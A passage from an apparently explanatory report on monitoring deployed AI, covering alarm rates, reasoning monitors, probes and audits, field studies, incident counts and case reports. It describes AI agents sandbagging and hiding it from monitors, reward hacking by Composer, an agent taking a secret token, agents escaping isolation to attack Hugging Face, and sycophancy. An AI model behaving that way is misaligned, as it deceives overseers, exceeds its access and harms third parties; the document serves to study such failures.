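The alternative is usually a person who approves each command, and people are bad at catching dangerous ones. Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. So the classifier's mistakes are a poor reason to go back to approving every command by hand.

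### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of a million actions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones. It will give 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $r$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.9%. Someone who investigates 100 alarms will on average find less than one real problem, and will probably start to skim. This is one way in which a correct warning can go unread.

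Raising the hit rate to 100% would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. Monitoring fewer actions is often easier. If only 10,000 of the million can do serious damage, for instance by deleting files or sending data outside the company, and these include all 10 harmful actions, the same monitor applied only to those gives 9 true alarms and about 10 false ones.

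The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens after each one. At a rate of 0.4%, auto mode would stop about 4,000 of every million harmless actions. That is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do its task, but not if a security engineer has to respond to each alarm.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents shows that low alarm rates are possible. According to SecurityBrief, the monitor checked tens of millions of agent runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alarms, or at most about 1 per 20,000 runs. Many came from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently, plus others. This is encouraging evidence that it catches misbehaviour, but the comparison leaves out any misbehaviour that neither the employees nor the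 monitor recognised.

### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read these steps as well as the model's actions. If an agent's code fails a test, the agent's reasoning may show whether the fault was an honest mistake when the code alone may not. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning can be useful evidence even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

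Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that training a model until its reasoning contains nothing alarming can teach it to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while it continues to misbehave.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains unusually detailed tests of whether such monitors work. A second model, the monitor, sees Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and answers questions about what Astra did. In some tests, the researchers slip a hint into the task and ask the monitor whether it influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps that led to a solution, or predict a property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a programming task. The score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines, is the share of problem cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it passes. A monitor that flags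 everything therefore scores zero.

On this measure, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when both models reasoned at greater length. Monitors given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because it hid them less well.

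Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. Researchers asked models to reason under odd constraints, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 word pieces, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar jump in separate tests. Reasoning monitors also have nothing to read when a model completes a task without writing out its reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra can do this for mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

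A model's control over its reasoning is more a warning sign than a measure of how well monitors work. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the link between control and monitor performance depends on the kind of control and the monitoring test. OpenAI therefore also directly told Astra to misbehave and, in some tests, to avoid detection. The table gives the share of cases that monitors caught.

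| What researchers told Astra to do | Monitor of reasoning only | Monitor of reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a forbidden target, with no mention of monitoring | 100% | 100% |
| Answer questions wrongly on purpose and hide it | Under 11% | Near 0% |
| Fail programming tasks on purpose and hide it | 0% | 2.1% |

The reasoning monitor in the last two rows looked specifically for deliberate failure, while the monitor with access to everything was the first layer of OpenAI's general system, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The important difference is between the rows. An attack leaves incriminating actions behind, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer, so a monitor has no evidence to find if the reasoning reveals nothing either.

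When the researchers merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less while carrying out the attack, and the reasoning monitor caught it less often. The monitor that also received Astra's actions still caught every attack. When Astra had to secretly do the long calculations for a hard mathematics problem while programming, a monitor with access to everything always noticed. OpenAI concludes that the risk is probably limited to misbehaviour that requires little written reasoning. These tests seem to support that conclusion, but models have recently become able to do much more without written reasoning.

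People disagree about why Astra has greater control over its reasoning and how long monitoring of reasoning will remain useful. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design in which part of the model's reasoning never appears as text, which worried safety researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original report had caused undue alarm, and the company says it is quite confident that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an outside commentary, predicts that monitoring of reasoning will very probably stop working within a year. OpenAI is less pessimistic, but says that further declines in monitorability would soon leave it much less able to detect many forms of misbehaviour.

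The decline also complicates OpenAI's favourable results for Astra. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or a less effective monitor. If every flag was correct, the monitor could explain the whole difference only if its hit rate for Astra was less than half its hit rate for Sol. That would be a large drop, and flagged actions such as stealing a token are fairly visible, so Astra probably did behave better on these tasks. The flags are not evidence about quiet failures of the kind that the monitor missed almost entirely.

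### Probes and audits

Researchers hope to avoid the problem of missing or misleading reasoning by reading a model's internal states. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from examples that people have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers. For activations $a$, it calculates

$$P(\text{dishonest}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

where training has set $w$ and $b$. The vector $w$ is a direction much like a persona vector, so here too someone has to know what to look for, and the probe may fail on a kind of dishonesty that was missing from its examples. OpenAI lists monitoring of activations among the alternatives it is investigating.

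Auditors sometimes have to search for a problem without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search by planting a hidden objective in a model and having teams try to find it. It is hard to tell from a single model which methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and further training made it less likely to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

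With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or alter internal states helped less. On the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, they made almost no difference. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

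Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent often didn't use them enough, couldn't tell useful signals from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable auditor than the small model they used, Claude Haiku 4.5, might therefore get more out of the same tools.

These success rates also come without a false-alarm rate. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the agent was not penalised for its nine other guesses. An owner who audits a real system doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour, and would have to investigate all ten guesses. To estimate how much of that work would be wasted, researchers would need to run the same audits on models with no planted behaviour.

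## Field studies and incident counts from deployed systems

Laboratory audits look for faults that researchers planted. Once a system has real customers, patients or competitors, nobody knows beforehand what will go wrong, and researchers rarely control what changes. How much a field study shows therefore depends mostly on the comparison it makes.

### A coding agent that retrains on its users

Cursor has described in unusual detail how its coding agent, Composer, learns from live use. According to Jackson and colleagues at the company, each cycle starts by recording how users respond to the agent's work. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, uses them to update all the model's weights, and releases the result if tests show no significant regressions. Because a cycle takes only about five hours, the rewards reflect the behaviour of the version being trained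 or one very close to it.

Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users over the same period. For Composer 1.5, it reports that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Because the groups worked at the same time, a change in what users were asking for can't easily explain the differences. But the company doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed that it is wrong.

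Composer also learned two bad habits. It calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally threw away every training example in which the call was invalid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success earns 1 point and a failure costs 1. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

A broken tool call earns 0 because it isn't scored, so it is the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half. Training led Composer to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting those calls as failures. Cursor doesn't explain how it discovered this behaviour.

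The other habit was asking needless questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. It began to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits. Some such questions are useful, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

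The underlying model could surely already ask a question or garble a command, but it acquired a tendency to do so when an honest attempt might lose points. Cursor could trace this tendency to the reward because it had the old versions and knew the scoring rules. A customer would have noticed only that the assistant had become oddly hesitant.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than a simulated environment does, as long as the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent learned to grant unreasonable refunds because satisfied customers gave it high ratings. Cursor is also reporting on itself, and on problems it has solved. It already tracks the edit rate, so it can notice a fall, but its account doesn't show how many habits affect nothing that the company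 measures.

### ChatGPT's changing answers

Outsiders usually have only a model's answers to compare. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published in July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether certain numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these figures as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

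Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days that its behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version tended to call everything prime and the June version tended to call everything composite. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood. The study had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

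Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their paper to test GPT-4 on a mix of prime and composite numbers. Its accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, about what guessing would achieve. The March version had evidently done more than guess, so part of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism was overstated. But the researchers attributed some of the fall to the June version not working step by step when asked, and a different prompt might have restored the ability. Once they removed the formatting marks, the June version's programs did better than the March version's.

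The models in this dispute are long out of date, but later tracking has the same problem. The hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues detect much smaller changes than the 2023 study could, but they don't show whether a service has gained or lost an ability. That would require testing both versions on a balanced set of tasks while the supplier still offers the old one.

### Pricing programs that arrive at high prices

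Shops and petrol stations use programs that set prices, and some of these programs learn from the resulting profits. If two rival programs both settle on high prices, a competition authority will want to know whether somebody programmed them to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed in simulation that nobody needs to. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each price is likely to be in each situation:

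$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the pair of prices from the previous round, $a$ is the program's new price, $\pi$ is the profit it earns and $s'$ is the resulting pair of prices. $\alpha$ sets how fast the program learns, and $\delta$ sets the weight it gives to later profit. The rule contains no instruction to cooperate with a rival, and the programs could not communicate.

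The researchers compared average profit, $\bar\pi$, with the profit under normal competition, $\pi_N$, and under a perfect monopoly, $\pi_M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

On a scale where 0 means full competition and 1 means full collusion, two competing programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and over the following rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. They had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep prices high.

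This is about as clear as evidence of learned behaviour gets, because the researchers wrote the whole program and knew it started without a pricing strategy. It is weaker evidence about real markets, since learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, although a company could train its program in a simulation first.

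Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in a 2020 working paper. Pricing software had become widely available there in 2017, but the researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Because stations that expect higher profits may be more likely to buy the software, the researchers also estimated its effect using the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters.

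Margins rose by about 9% on average after stations adopted the software, but not at stations without a nearby competitor. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins didn't change if one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. This suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, those without nearby competitors should have gained too.

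We can be less sure that the software learned to do this. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted it, and the researchers interpret the delay as a sign of learning. But the delay could also have occurred if a programmer had written a fixed rule to match any price cut within minutes. Undercutting a station with such a rule brings in few extra customers, so its rival may eventually stop trying. In that case the people who run the rival station would have learned, not the software. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that fast automatic reactions can raise prices without any collusion. To settle whether the software learned, an investigator would need to give the same rival prices to the program as installed and as it was a year later.

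In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market and keep notes on their plans and insights. The instructions didn't mention collusion, yet within a few hundred rounds the agents were setting prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. Since the agents needed so few rounds, they were probably drawing on what the model already knew about pricing. If so, the high prices came partly from the model's original abilities, partly from the instructions and partly from the notes.

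### Clinical models and their own effects

Hospitals use programs that predict which patients will deteriorate, and these can become less accurate even if they never change. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built several models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They tested the models on records from the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but increasingly overestimated that risk. An owner who checks only the ranking would miss this error, and doctors who act on a fixed threshold would get more and more unnecessary warnings. This is a clear case of environment shift, because the models were tested only on old records and could not have influenced anyone's treatment.

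The environment can also change within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at 24 US hospitals from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared the period before the first wave of COVID-19 with the wave itself. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of these patients really were in danger, so we can't tell from the count how many alerts were false, but we can see how much extra work an unchanged program can suddenly create.

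Another problem is that a model doctors act on changes the data it will later learn from. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same warning signs, and 400 of them would die without extra care. The model estimates their risk at 40%, doctors treat them early, and only 200 die. If the developer retrains the model on these records without accounting for the early treatment, it will learn that the signs mean a 20% risk. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the model will then raise no alarm for the next 1,000 such patients, and deaths may rise back to 400.

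Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect by simulating doctors' responses to predictive models, using data from 130,000 real intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would die, then measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly did not flag. After one round of retraining on data that its own use had altered, a model for predicting deaths lost 9 to 39% of its specificity. A second model for predicting deaths, built after doctors had begun using a kidney-injury model, lost 8 to 15%. The loss depended on how often the doctors followed the models' advice and how well the treatment worked.

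The feedback can also make a harmful model look good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a model that predicts which cancer patients will die soon. If doctors withhold a treatment from these patients because it seems pointless, more of them die soon, and the model's predictions come true. The paper proves that a model can do harm in this way and still rank patients well by risk after doctors start using it.

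A model's accuracy after release is a poor guide by itself to whether it helps patients, because a useful model may seem to decline when doctors prevent the deaths it predicts, and a harmful one may seem reliable. A hospital can distinguish these cases better if it records which alerts doctors saw and how they responded. The strongest comparison would be with similar patients whose doctors saw no alerts, but once a hospital believes the alerts work, withholding them is hard to justify.

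### Counting incidents

Field studies follow a system chosen in advance. Incident collections gather reports of problems from many systems, so they can reveal failures that nobody was looking for.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory looks for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers didn't intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a ban. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X that included a picture or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model filtered these down to 183,420, which Claude Opus 4.6 then scored from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Of these, 895 scored at least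 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, 516 of which scored 5.

Two people also scored 52 of the posts, and Claude agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to detect a small false-alarm rate. If Claude wrongly accepted one post in 400, about 460 posts would be false alarms, half of all those that counted.

Over the period, monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9-fold. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so people posting more complaints is not a sufficient explanation. Even so, the count $C$ depends on three things:

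$$C = N \times r \times s$$

$N$ is the number of times people use agents, $r$ is the share of uses that go wrong, and $s$ is the share of those that somebody notices and posts about with good evidence. If $N$ grew 2.9-fold and $s$ grew 1.7-fold, the count would rise 4.9-fold even if $r$ stayed the same. Such growth is quite possible because several new agents came out in those months. Nobody outside the companies knows $N$, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how prone models are to scheme.

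The observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But it had already recorded 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the method changed, the count must have fallen by about half before June, and much of July's rise was a return to the early spring level. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the total for 2026 was more than 1,600 by late August, mostly from software developers. A Mint column from mid-November still gives "more than 1,600", so that figure probably leaves out the autumn.

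METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller collection from an organisation that tests AI models. By May 2026 it had 44 cases in which an agent clearly and, in METR's judgement, deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, from which its staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from anonymous companies. Anthropic's models make up much of the list because Anthropic published the details, so the list can't be used to judge whether they misbehave more than others. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, but says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

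Older collections rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, compared with 101 from August to October 2025. These figures partly reflect how fast the editors work, since Atherton (2025) notes that some events surfaced late. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists about 19,000 incidents and hazards. Its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all of the observatory's 300 or more July incidents, so one collection can count hundreds of incidents where another counts one. The OECD also notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

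| Collection | Main source | One entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | An incident with a score of at least 5 out of 9 | Over 1,600 in 2026 by late August |
| METR | Its own tests and company reports | A deliberate act against the user's intentions | 44 by May 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Largely news reports | An incident that the editors accept | 148 added from May to July 2026 |
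| OECD monitor | News reports | An event or hazard in the news | About 19,000 in total |

Companies have far more material. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public sources aren't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most informative records, such as internal logs.

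Public reports are weaker still as evidence of causes. A user's screenshot of an agent deleting files it was told to keep doesn't show whether the cause was the scaffold, the agent's notes, its original weights or a recent update. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstanding could also explain many of the more harmful incidents they found, including deleted databases. Some posts include a confession generated by the agent that it broke a rule on purpose, but a model can produce a plausible confession without any record of what caused its action.

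Even the developer may be unable to find the cause of unexpected behaviour. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the material they read, but said in November 2026 that it was "uncertain". METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

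## Incidents traced to their causes: case reports

Investigators have published causes for a few incidents, including a 1967 plane crash, four chatbot failures and a 2026 break-in by AI agents. In each case, they had to work out which layer of the system produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was there from the start, and why earlier checks had missed it.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft that reached the edge of space. On 15 November 1967, the third went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. That aircraft was the only one of the three with an adaptive flight control system, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*.

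This controller, the MH-96, did much less than a neural network does. For each axis of movement it adjusted a single number, the gain, which set how strongly it reacted to errors. For the nose's movement up and down, a simplified version is

$$\delta = k\,(q_{\text{target}} - q)$$

Here $q$ is how fast the nose is turning, $q_{\text{target}}$ is the desired rate, and $\delta$ is how far the controller moves the tail surfaces. In thin air these surfaces have little effect, so the gain $k$ has to be high. In dense air, the same gain makes the aircraft overcorrect and start to oscillate. The MH-96 kept raising the gain until it detected a slight oscillation, then lowered it.

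Adams's aircraft came out of a spin at around 120,000 feet, but in a steep dive. The air at 65,000 feet, near where the aircraft broke up, is more than ten times as dense as at 120,000, so the gain needed to fall fast. The gain stayed too high, and the aircraft pitched up and down violently until it came apart.

The accident board had flight data sent by radio, and film from a cockpit camera that searchers found two weeks later. It concluded that Adams had drifted off his heading because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. An electrical disturbance had also weakened the controls and added to his workload. The board blamed the MH-96 for the break-up.

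Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. They returned to the crash in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). Their simulation supports the board's view of the controller, although simulating a known crash can show that a proposed cause is sufficient but cannot rule out others.

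The controller's rule for adjusting the gain was original, but it acquired the high gain during the flight. That gain became dangerous only in conditions the aircraft hadn't flown in before. This was the aircraft's 65th free flight. By the 3/n bound, 64 flights without a loss are compatible with losing the aircraft about once in 21 flights.

### Tay and its users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft soon took it offline. Little published evidence supports the common claim that users taught Tay to be offensive.

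*“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) quotes Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, whose explanation was that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack that Microsoft had failed to foresee. Lee didn't say what the vulnerability was.

Users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written, and this produced some of its worst posts, according to Neowin's *Microsoft we're deeply sorry for unintended offensive tweets from Tay chatbot*. A fresh copy of Tay would have repeated the same sentences, so this behaviour was original rather than learned.

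eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes a progression from parroting users to offensive statements of Tay's own. That could mean that Tay's memory or weights had changed, but Tay may also just have been responding to provocative messages. Microsoft could have tested this by putting the same neutral questions to the released version and to the version that had spent a day on Twitter. It published no such comparison.

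Microsoft had stress-tested Tay before release, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for Tay chatbot's offensive tweets*, and about 40 million people in China were using Microsoft's earlier chatbot, XiaoIce. But Tay was partly an experiment in moving this kind of chatbot to a different culture, so Microsoft could infer little from XiaoIce's record about what American Twitter users would try.

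### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become too eager to please. In one example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder, and ChatGPT replied with sayings that celebrated hunger. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

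OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes. It later added that the update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{ratings}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total when $w$ exceeds 0.4. A developer who raises $w$ from 0.3 to 0.5 will therefore train the model towards flattery, even though the answers' scores haven't changed.

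The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured whether users were pleased, the same thing that had distorted the training.

Returning to the previous version works like a layer swap, so it is good evidence that the fault came with the update. The evidence that the ratings caused it is weaker, because OpenAI thought other changes in the update, such as those to memory and newer data, might also have contributed, and it published no experiment that removed them one at a time. Language models had flattered people before, so the training probably strengthened an original tendency. ChatGPT did not learn to flatter during conversations, although users did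 supply the ratings.

### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The posts resembled Tay's, but xAI gave a different cause. xAI said that an update to the code around the model had accidentally added outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the code was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

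The company said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. It then ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three instructions to Grok, which Willison (2025) reproduces: not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Together, these instructions could make Grok match a hateful post instead of objecting to it.

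Ablation is one of the best ways to find the instruction responsible, because the weights and the test posts can stay the same. But xAI didn't publish how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. It also said that the fault was independent of the underlying model, which the ablations can't establish without giving the same instructions to several models.

Others suspected additional causes. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) noted that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the previous weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that Grok's training probably also played a role. These explanations are compatible with xAI's account. Grok hadn't learned anything new between 7 and 8 July, so the ability to write such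 posts was original, and the new instructions led Grok to use it.

### Three faults that looked like a worse Claude

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse, and some suspected the company of secretly saving money on the model. Anthropic's investigation found three separate faults in the software and servers that run Claude, whose weights had not changed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system pick lower-quality responses too often.

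The routing fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to the status notice in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). At first it affected only about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that early complaints looked like normal variation, but that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

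A fault that affects 0.8% of requests lowers an average test score by at most 0.8 percentage points, which normal variation easily hides. If the fault occurred at random, someone who sent 100 requests would still have a 55% chance of encountering it at least once. In the actual incident, however, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some people therefore had repeated trouble while others had none, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

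Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company's checks failed. The company had tested new versions on benchmarks and on a small share of traffic, but Claude often recovered from isolated errors, so the test scores barely changed. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had seen a problem.

The engineers found the causes by matching the complaints to the dates of software changes, undoing some of those changes and reproducing the errors. The third fault took longest to trace because it came and went depending on unrelated operations, and could disappear when they switched on debugging tools. It came from an old error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. A workaround had hidden the error until Anthropic removed the workaround in August. Even ordinary code can therefore contain a hidden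 fault that looks newly acquired when it appears.

This is the best documented of the chatbot cases because Anthropic described each fault in enough technical detail for outside engineers to judge. It also shows that a model's answers can change suddenly without anyone changing the model, contrary to a common assumption.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan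 to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The company had several chances to notice earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they advise that the test can continue |
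| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage that agents caused and fix the weaknesses they find |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack 69 days after the first note, and four days after the victim had announced it. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know how significant the message board was, although other staff had seen it weeks before. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but its monitors for agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after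 studying the incident and knew what to look for.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It reviewed the recorded reasoning from earlier training runs and found that agents increasingly searched their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts and passed data through unauthorised channels. Some of this was reward hacking, which the training reinforced. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but copied the original and received a high score.

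The tasks also contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join in.

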